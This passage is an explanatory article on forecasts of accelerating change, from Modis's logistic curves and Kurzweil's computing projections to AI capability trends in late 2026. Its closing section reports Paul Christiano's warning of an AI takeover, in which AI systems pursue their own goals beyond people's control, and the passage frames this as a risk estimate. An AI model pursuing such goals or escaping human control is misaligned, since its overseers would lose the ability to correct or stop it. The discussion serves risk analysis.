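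## What is expected after the date: slowdown, a new S-curve or a break

No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who takes a singular date seriously must expect growth to depart from the fitted hyperbola before then. The hyperbola cannot be used to predict what follows, so forecasts rest on further assumptions, mostly about limits on growth.

### Modis's bell curve

Modis expects the growth of complexity to slow because he believes that all natural growth is logistic, including the spread of rumours and new technologies.

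Modis (2026) also argues from physics in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, comparing society to a cup of coffee with cream. The cup is easy to describe when the cream floats on top and when it has fully mixed in, but not while it swirls. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. But a cup of coffee is close to a closed system, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Modis (2024) himself calls the world of his milestones an open system in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. The comparison shows that complexity can fall, but not that society's complexity must fall soon.

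To find a date, Modis assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the years until the next one. The complexity added, C, is then one divided by the interval, which is the milestone rate under another name. He plots C against the milestone's number, x, and fits the bell curve that describes the speed of logistic growth:

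C = Mb/[(1 + e^(−b(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(b(x − x₀)))].

C peaks at x₀ with a height of Mb/4. In his 2002 study, Modis obtained M = 0.1375, b = 0.7735 and x₀ = 27.89, which put the peak just before milestone 28, the Internet, at about 1990. Well before the peak, each interval is shorter than the last by a factor of e^b, or 2.17. The interval is 37.6 years at the peak and lengthens afterwards.

An exponential curve fitted the same data slightly less well. If it were correct, a fit this poor or worse would occur by chance 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the logistic curve, so the data ruled out neither. Modis chose the logistic curve partly on common sense, because the exponential curve implied that milestones would soon be five days apart. The table shows the dates from both fits and from his 2025 update.

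| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential, 2002 data | Logistic, 2002 data | Logistic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, already counted) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

The exponential forecast failed because nobody had identified four such milestones by 2020. The logistic forecast did better but also missed. If AI counts as a milestone, it came 28 years after the Internet, but the shortest interval on the 2002 curve is 37.6 years. The updated curve has a shortest interval of about 26 years and peaks around 2020. The estimated turning point moved about 30 years later in the 23 years between the two curves.

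No data yet support the falling half of the bell curve. In Modis's newer list, no interval between milestones is longer than the one before, and the last five are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The curve gives 27 to 29 years for the next interval, so even a milestone in 2050 would not confirm a decline. The first clearly longer interval would end between 2085 and 2092. But a milestone of the same rank in the 2030s would contradict the curve, provided people could agree on its rank.

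That agreement matters because the calculation assumes that all milestones are equally important. Modis defends this assumption by arguing that every event on his list reshaped what followed. But if AI were twice as important as the Internet, it would add twice as much complexity for the same interval. The forecast drop in added complexity from AI to the next milestone is less than a third, so an error of that size in judging importance could hide a real drop or produce a false one.

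Modis also suggests that the decline may result from smaller yearly increases in world population. On his fitted curve, the yearly increase peaks in 1997, about 25 years before complexity does, and newborns need about that long to grow up and contribute. He does not consider this proof, and two smooth curves that peak at different times are weak evidence that one causes the other.

### A slowdown already under way

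Korotayev reaches a similar conclusion from his hyperbolas. He sees no reason to expect an enormous acceleration of technology around 2027 or 2029, and treats these dates as signs of an inflection point that the world is already passing. His main evidence is that population and economic output stopped growing hyperbolically in about 1973. Korotayev adds that Grinchenko, who calculated a singularity date of 1981, also thinks evolution has been slowing since then.

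Modis's milestones do not yet show such a turn. By Korotayev's equation, the next milestone should have come about 17 years after the Internet. It took 28 years, which was still shorter than the previous interval of 46 years. Progress was therefore still speeding up, but it had fallen behind Korotayev's hyperbolic curve. If the intervals between comparable milestones keep shrinking, Korotayev will have placed the inflection point too early, even if the pace never catches up with his curve.

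Korotayev also cites the physicist Jonathan Huebner, whose paper *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) compared a model of unlimited exponential progress with one in which technology approaches an economic limit. The model with a limit fitted better. By that model, technology had reached 85% of its limit in 2005 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

Huebner used a list of 7,200 innovations since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number in each period by world population. According to Reason (2005), this rate peaked in 1873. Huebner also found that American patents per person peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

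Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprinted news article, gives Huebner's rate of innovation as seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. But the world's population had grown from about 550 million in 1600 to about 6.5 billion in 2005, so the yearly total had risen from about 4 to 45. Huebner expected the rate per person to fall to its Dark Ages level in 2024, but accepted that the total would still be far higher than it was then. His figures suggest that inventors have become less productive, but not that the world is changing more slowly.

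John Smart, the futurist who proposed STEM compression, replied that innovations had become harder to notice rather than rarer, because more of them happen inside machines. A car built in 2005 looked much like one from 1975 but contained dozens of small computers. If he is right, machine performance should keep improving as fast as before even while lists of inventions grow more slowly.

Lists can also be biased against the recent past, because historians need time to decide which inventions mattered. In defence of Huebner, the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between his figures and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it cannot confirm a decline after that.

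The decline in Huebner's patent series did not last. In 2019 the US patent office granted about 167,000 patents for inventions by US residents, or about 510 per million people. In 1915 it granted about 430 per million, including those to foreigners. Changes in patent law make the comparison imperfect.

### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Anyone who predicts a slowdown has to estimate a ceiling, and the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about it. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at about 5% a year, with a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling.

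| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 40 | 6.95 | 7.34 | 7.39 |
| 60 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 80 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 129 | 148 |
| 200 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,026 |

After 40 years the quantity has grown about sevenfold, but the three values are still within about 6% of one another. Real data are even less informative, because the forecaster must also estimate the growth rate. An exponential curve with a growth rate of 4.85% instead of 5% stays within 1.5% of the first column for all 40 years.

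When an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling, the difference is 15%, which Modis takes as the point where nobody can confuse the two. If a trend shows no such deviation from an exponential, its ceiling must be at least seven times the present level and could be far higher.

Modis tries to supply the missing upper limit. He argues that a process below about 10% of its final size cannot seriously affect society, so any trend that already matters can grow only about tenfold more. But farming had already transformed human life when the world's population was a few tens of millions, less than 1% of today's.

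Modis's fits to world population show how much the ceiling of an S-curve depends on the period of data used. A curve fitted to the figures since 1950 gives about 9 billion people in 2040, when growth is nearing its end. One fitted to the figures since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He puts the uncertainty of the larger figure at up to 75% either way, so even the low end is more than 400 billion.

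The method has had successes. Using data up to 1988, Modis estimated that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, when other forecasts were far more alarming. Deaths followed his curve until about 1995, and then new drugs reduced them.

Other forecasts failed. Modis expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it averaged about 2.4% a year over the next decade, up from about 1.8% between 2000 and 2012, a period that included a deep recession. He also put the ceiling for Internet use at 72% of Americans and, outside the United States and the European Union, at 33% of people within ten years. More than 90% of Americans now use it, as do over two thirds of people worldwide. Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth after a pause, which makes such a forecast difficult to refute because any growth beyond the ceiling can count as the start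 of another S-curve.

Sometimes that is the right description. Modis's S-curve for American oil began to separate from an exponential around 1951, at about 20% of its ceiling. Annual production peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades. Then hydraulic fracturing made more deposits profitable to drill, and production rose well above the old peak.

### Chains of S-curves

LePoire (2023) applies this idea to the whole of history in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*. In this account, growth in a new environment, or niche, is rapid at first and slows as resources run short, until the discovery of another niche starts the cycle again.

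In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire distinguishes three great phases by how they store information: life in DNA, from 5 billion years ago; humans in brains, from 5 million years ago; and civilisation in writing, from 5,000 years ago. He divides each phase into about six smaller S-curves, each starting √10, or about 3.16, times closer to the present than the one before. Six such steps make a factor of 1,000, which is the ratio between the start dates of successive great phases.

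The overall shape of a chain of S-curves like this resembles a hyperbola. If each curve multiplies some quantity by 3.16 and takes 1/3.16 as long as the one before, and the first lasts 1,000 years, the whole infinite series lasts about 1,460 years.

| S-curves completed | Years since the start | Level | Years left | Level × years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.16 | 462 | 1,462 |
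| 2 | 1,316 | 10 | 146 | 1,462 |
| 3 | 1,416 | 31.6 | 46.2 | 1,462 |
| 4 | 1,448 | 100 | 14.6 | 1,462 |

The last column is constant, so the points lie exactly on a hyperbola, although growth nearly stops at the end of every S-curve. A historian with only one figure for each phase could not distinguish this chain of S-curves from a single self-reinforcing process. A historian with more detailed figures could, because only the chain stalls regularly. The difference affects the forecast because a chain can end whenever people fail to find a new niche, however regular it has been until then.

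LePoire's dates are weak evidence that history follows such a chain, because he seems to have rounded them to fit the scheme. From the origin of life onwards, every date is 5 or 15 followed by zeros. He puts agriculture at 15,000 years ago and industry at 150, but agriculture began closer to 11,000 years ago and steam-powered industry about 250. He presents the table as a possible way to organise events.

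He also proposes an equation that begins as a hyperbola and ends like an S-curve:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²,

where y is the share of the ceiling reached so far. If y starts at 1% and grows by about 1% a year, the pure hyperbola becomes infinite in year 100. In LePoire's equation, the percentage growth rate peaks in year 105 and y passes half its ceiling in year 108. A singular date could therefore be a good estimate of an inflection point, as Korotayev supposes. World population did not behave this way, since its growth rate peaked almost six decades before its singular date.

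LePoire expects history after the inflection point to roughly mirror the past, with three more great phases, each slower than the last. In his analysis of physics, he divides the field into about seven successive S-curves and expects string physics to be half complete in 2030 and 80% complete in 2090. But physicists can't judge what share of a subject they have discovered until they know how much there was to find.

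In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire asks what determines how close a society gets to its singular date before it slows. He imagines an industrial revolution without fossil fuels, which might have slowed much earlier. If he is right, the date of the slowdown depends on available energy, which curves fitted to milestones do not include.

Modis also builds large S-curves out of smaller ones, but in his model the smaller curves last longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter towards its end. A worker who notices that product names change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. In his milestone model, however, the intervals are shortest in the middle. Shorter and shorter steps can therefore mean that growth is nearly over or that it is approaching its fastest, depending on which model applies.

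### Cities that must keep innovating

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues give a reason for the shrinking intervals. They compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities vary as N^β, where N is population. The exponent β was about 1.12 for total wages, 1.27 for new patents and 0.83 for road surface. A city with twice the population therefore has about 2.17 times the wages and 2.41 times the patents, but only 1.78 times the road surface.

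They then assumed that a city spends its output on maintaining its present residents and adding new ones:

g(dN/dt) = Y₀N^β − rN.

Here Y₀N^β is output, r is the upkeep of one resident, and g is the output needed to add one. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all output and the city stops growing. If β is above 1, output grows faster than upkeep, and a city that starts large enough reaches an infinite population at a finite date.

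Resources would run out before the singular date, so Bettencourt and colleagues expect stagnation or collapse unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. Larger cities would reach their singular dates sooner. If β is 1.12 and upkeep is small, a city ten times as large as another would take about three quarters as long. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that innovations must come at ever shorter intervals.

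This conclusion depends on how much time each innovation adds. Suppose a city has 100 years left and, after 50 of them, an innovation doubles the remaining time. The city then has 100 years again, so one such innovation every 50 years would be enough indefinitely. The intervals between innovations have to shrink only if later innovations add less time.

The exponents are also uncertain. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways. Most quantities they measured rose roughly in proportion to population, and the exponents for the rest varied considerably with the choice of boundaries. If β is really 1, the model predicts exponential growth and no singularity.

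A comparison between cities also doesn't show how one city grows. New York had 7.9 million people in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020, although it became much richer. As with world population, extra output raised incomes instead of making the population grow ever faster. The model could still apply to economic output, but it would need an equation for investment instead of one for adding residents.

### A fork in history

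The Russian psychologist Akop Nazaretyan expected a deeper change than a slowdown or another S-curve. He placed it around the middle of this century and thought it would matter more than the rise of farming or industry. He saw three possible outcomes: civilisation could destroy itself and much of the biosphere, stop developing and slowly decline, or enter a new stage in which intelligence becomes a force beyond the Earth.

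Nazaretyan's explanation is that societies survive only if their self-restraint keeps up with their technology. Better weapons or tools let societies destroy their neighbours or their own resources, so societies that fail to develop new restraints disappear. The argument is circular if survival is the only evidence of restraint. He therefore proposed an independent measure, the share of people who die by violence, and argued that it had not risen over the millennia although weapons had become far deadlier. Even if he is right, this evidence concerns past societies and gives no date for a final test.

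Almost any future would fit one of his three outcomes, so only the timing could be proved wrong. If the world in 2100 were richer and more technically advanced but still developing at an ordinary pace, there would have been no fork.

Panov expects a different law to replace his accelerating sequence, because near the singular date crises would follow one another faster than any society could respond. He calls this turning point the "crisis of crises". In LePoire's summary, resources and the time needed to try out new technologies and cultures both limit the pace. The margin of error for Panov's singular date ended in 2019, so the old sequence is already over.

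Among other changes, Panov expects science to slow down after the date. If research costs rose by 5% a year and the economy grew by 3%, the share of output spent on research would double about every 36 years. Starting at 2%, it would reach 100% in about 200 years, so the growth of research would have to slow long before then. Panov has suggested that a civilisation in this position might look for new knowledge in signals from other civilisations, though there is no evidence of such signals so far.

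Growth in research spending slowed to 2.9% in 2024 and a projected 2.3% in 2025, the weakest in more than a decade, according to the *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The slowdown could be temporary, and spending does not measure discoveries. Panov's forecast would fail if discoveries kept multiplying without research taking a growing share of the world's output, which could happen if machines made research much cheaper.

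## Computing and artificial intelligence as a test of the forecasts

Computing is a better test of the idea of accelerating change than a list of milestones, because engineers measure it directly and several of the forecast dates have already passed. Kurzweil based his best-known predictions on computing. He derived his date for the singularity, 2045, from its falling price, not from his graph of milestones.

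### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops in technology. People use each generation of tools to make the next, as when engineers design a chip on computers that contain earlier chips. Better products also attract more money for research, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil applies the same law to biological evolution, in which DNA and later the body plans of the first animals made further changes easier.

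Any technology eventually reaches a limit, so its growth follows an S-curve. According to Kurzweil, a new technology then takes over and growth continues. He counts five technologies in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and flat chips to be replaced by three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

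This explains how growth can outlast a technology, but not why a successor must be ready in time. Passenger aircraft changed from propellers to jets, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Nanotube circuits have not become the dominant technology in computing. Much of the recent progress has come from specialised processors for graphics and AI, which are still integrated circuits.

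Kurzweil also addresses the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He argues that technology depends mainly on knowledge built up at earlier stages, and that computing will not approach its physical limits this century. This is a good answer to the concern that ideas will run out, but a shortage of chip factories or power stations could limit growth much sooner.

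Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 well-known machines of the 20th century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The points therefore curved upward even on a semi-logarithmic graph, and he concluded that growth was double exponential.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he derives this from two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W, and computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power:

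V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

That is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also multiplies the rate at which knowledge grows, and N itself grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. The curve he fitted to the machines is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. It gives 0.00001 for 1900 and 2.5 billion for 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to just over one in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Like any double exponential, the curve has no singular date from which Kurzweil could have read off 2045.

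### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

To predict dates for AI from the growth of computing power, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, and noted that simulating every connection in detail might take 10¹⁹. By his formula, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in about 2023 and of ten billion brains in about 2049.

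Kurzweil first predicted in a 1999 book that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell it from a person. He expected the hardware to be cheap enough some years earlier, and the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs his argument, objects that he never converted this progress into a number of years. His date for the software is therefore largely a judgement, unlike his date for the hardware, which he calculated.

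The reconstruction of 2045 runs as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which buys 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will match the whole of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
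5. Kurzweil considers this a profound enough change to call it the singularity.

The choice of a billion as the threshold is hard to justify. As AI Impacts points out, it is unclear why machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform the world. Equality as the threshold would have put the date more than a decade earlier. The steps also compare the computers built in one year with all living brains, when the natural comparison is with all the computers in use.

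### The 2024 restatement

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and to extend their minds millions of times over by 2045. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical to comprehend today, and does not expect the rate of change to become infinite. According to Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, Kurzweil thought AI still lacked common sense, enough memory for context, and a grasp of social nuances such as tone of voice.

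The book updates his computing figures. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he puts the latest level at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The table compares these figures with his 2005 formula.

| | 2005 formula | Kurzweil's later figures |
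|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000, 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Calculations per second for $1,000, 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Growth, 2005 to 2023 | 220,000-fold | 11,200-fold |
| Average doubling time | 12 months | 16 months |

The formula was accurate in 2005 and about 20 times too high in 2023. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap. Computing power per dollar grew very fast, but its growth rate did not keep rising as the double exponential required. Kurzweil's description of the trend has changed accordingly. In 2001 he stressed that the points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) he called the same trend "an absolutely straight line".

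If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2029, which is consistent with Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI. But it will not buy 10²⁶ until about 2073. Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date for the singularity, even though at this rate a trillion dollars' worth of new computers that year would be about 460 times as powerful as all human brains, rather than a billion times.

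### AI trends in late 2026

Computing per dollar is only one influence on AI. Researchers now also track the computing used to train the leading models, the models' abilities, and their contribution to AI research.

| Measure | Growth | Form | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading models | About 5 times a year | Exponential | 2020–2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes half the time | Doubles every 197 days, or every 131 since 2023 | Exponential, with a speed-up | 2019–2026 |
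| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year, then 14 | Two straight lines | 2022–2026 |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI leads at Anthropic | From 1% to 26% | Too short to tell | March–August 2026 |

Globaia reports in an overview of AI data that the computing used to train AI models grows fivefold each year, doubling about every five months. By Kurzweil's figures, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.7 a year, so companies must supply most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. If the cost of a $1 billion training run tripled every year, it would exceed the world's present annual output in about 11 years. This growth therefore has to slow within the next decade or so, unless chips improve much faster than they have.

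*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The doubling times in the table come from METR's January update (METR, 2026).

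METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a hyperbola on data up to March 2025. Later figures support this for the series as a whole. The time horizon has doubled about 15 times, but its doubling time has fallen by only about a third. On a simple hyperbola, the doubling time would have halved with each doubling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. Its scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The leading score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026. A straight line on such an index can describe exponential progress. For example, in the statistical model that the research group Epoch AI used for a similar index of mathematical ability, each additional point multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by the same factor.

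Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested directly for a singularity by fitting eight kinds of curve, including an exponential and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described these best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering and first appeared in 2024. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on single measures, so the data did not rule out a hyperbola. Progress has since been faster than the steeper line. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to the leading model in November 2026, the index rose by about 19 points a year, compared with the 14 Epoch AI had found for reasoning models.

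The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of work. The three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

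### AI's share of AI research

The AI company Anthropic has divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task. Globaia reports that the share led by AI was 1% in March 2026 and rose to 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26% over the next five months. "Led" means the AI did most of a task and a person approved the result. No task was fully automated. A share cannot rise above 100%, so this growth must eventually follow some kind of S-curve, but six data points are too few to show which kind.

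METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI assistance speeds up AI development. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method, and the estimate that included other companies' models was 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

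Other evidence supports the same conclusion but shows why a speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that each researcher's output has therefore at least doubled, if the code is as good as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not give them more of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress.

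### The self-improvement equation

A simple equation shows where such feedback could lead:

dA/dt = cA^φ.

A is the ability of AI, c is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. The equation is the same as the one for the finite-time singularity, with φ in place of 1 + k. In the table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 per year.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
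|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | no meaningful value |

Whether self-improving AI leads to an explosion depends on φ. If φ is 0.5, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. Only values above 1 produce a singularity at a finite date.

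Kurzweil gives the same equation in his 2005 appendix and notes that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. His own model uses an exponent of exactly 1 and gets its extra acceleration from spending. Its growth rate is proportional to spending, so doubling the budget should halve the doubling time. Spending on computing has risen greatly since 2005, but by his figures the doubling time has not shortened. With a fixed budget, chip makers' progress would have slowed, which suggests a φ below 1 for hardware.

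The evidence for AI software is mixed. A straight line on a capability index would correspond to a φ of 1 if AI were improving itself unaided. But companies increased training compute about fivefold a year over the same period, and people still did most of the research, so the feedback alone could have been much weaker. The speed-up at Anthropic is better evidence of feedback because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause.

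Even so, a φ above 1 would require the pace to keep rising. Researchers who start using a powerful tool may double their speed once and then stay at that speed. An analysis by the group Scheme, cited by Globaia, found that such a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-feeding loop does. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, a steady pace would produce about two years' worth of earlier progress in 2027, while a loop would produce four to five years' worth.

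Redwood Research's guess gives a rough idea of what a loop requires. If working five times as fast only doubles progress, then λ, the exponent on research effort in growth economists' research equation, is about 0.43. When AI does all the research, φ equals 1 + λ − β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. An explosion would require φ above 1, and therefore β below 0.43. Nobody has measured β well for AI research. This λ reflects only the researchers' speed, so more computing for experiments would make the condition easier to meet.

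### Forecasts and events

Kurzweil's forecasts were more accurate for AI than for the hardware he expected to produce it. By his own account, experts at a Stanford conference held after his 1999 prediction expected human-level AI to take about a hundred years on average. His date of 2029 now looks plausible, even though computing per dollar fell far short of what his formula predicted. AI researchers also took a different route from the one he expected, training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and later on problems with checkable answers, without first working out how the brain works. His forecast may therefore prove right for reasons other than the ones he gave.

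Specialists have had trouble with much shorter forecasts. According to Globaia, three months before METR's report, even the most optimistic member of the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR found. All six of the project's forecasters now expect an AI that can match the best human AI researchers in 2027. When a group revises its dates this much within one season, its forecasts probably have wide margins of error in both directions.

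Rapid progress in AI counts against the claim, defended in different forms by Modis and Korotayev, that technology in general is slowing down. If inventors were running out of important things to invent, an acceleration in the ability of machines in several fields at once would be surprising. The evidence against a slowdown outside those fields is weaker, because world output has not accelerated in the same way, and programming and mathematics are a small part of the economy.

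Progress in AI does not confirm a law of accelerating change covering four billion years. The longest series of AI measurements covers seven years, and its growth is closer to two successive exponentials than to the hyperbola seen in the milestone lists. Larger budgets, better chips and new training methods caused the progress. Someone could have predicted rapid progress from these causes alone, so it does not support the law over an explanation based only on them.

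Kurzweil gives 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and Korotayev's hyperbola for Modis's milestones becomes infinite in the same year. The two results are almost unrelated, because Korotayev's date depends mainly on the interval between 1950 and the Internet, which Kurzweil did not use in his calculation.

### Christiano's warning and the case for slower effects

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow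 a government would exist within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is higher than his estimate for a takeover, presumably because a system with that ability might not use it. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a different future in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay published the same month. They also call AI transformative and think its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that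 it leads to superintelligence, and they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

Much of the disagreement concerns whether ordinary organisations have to adopt AI before it can change the world. A hospital or court needs years to reorganise its work around a new tool, however capable the tool is. Christiano's scenario largely avoids that delay because the crucial improvements happen inside a few AI companies. He thinks even a system trained entirely within a data centre could be too capable for people to control. His forecast could therefore come true when most of the economy has hardly begun to adapt, so slow economic growth over the next three years would be little evidence against it.
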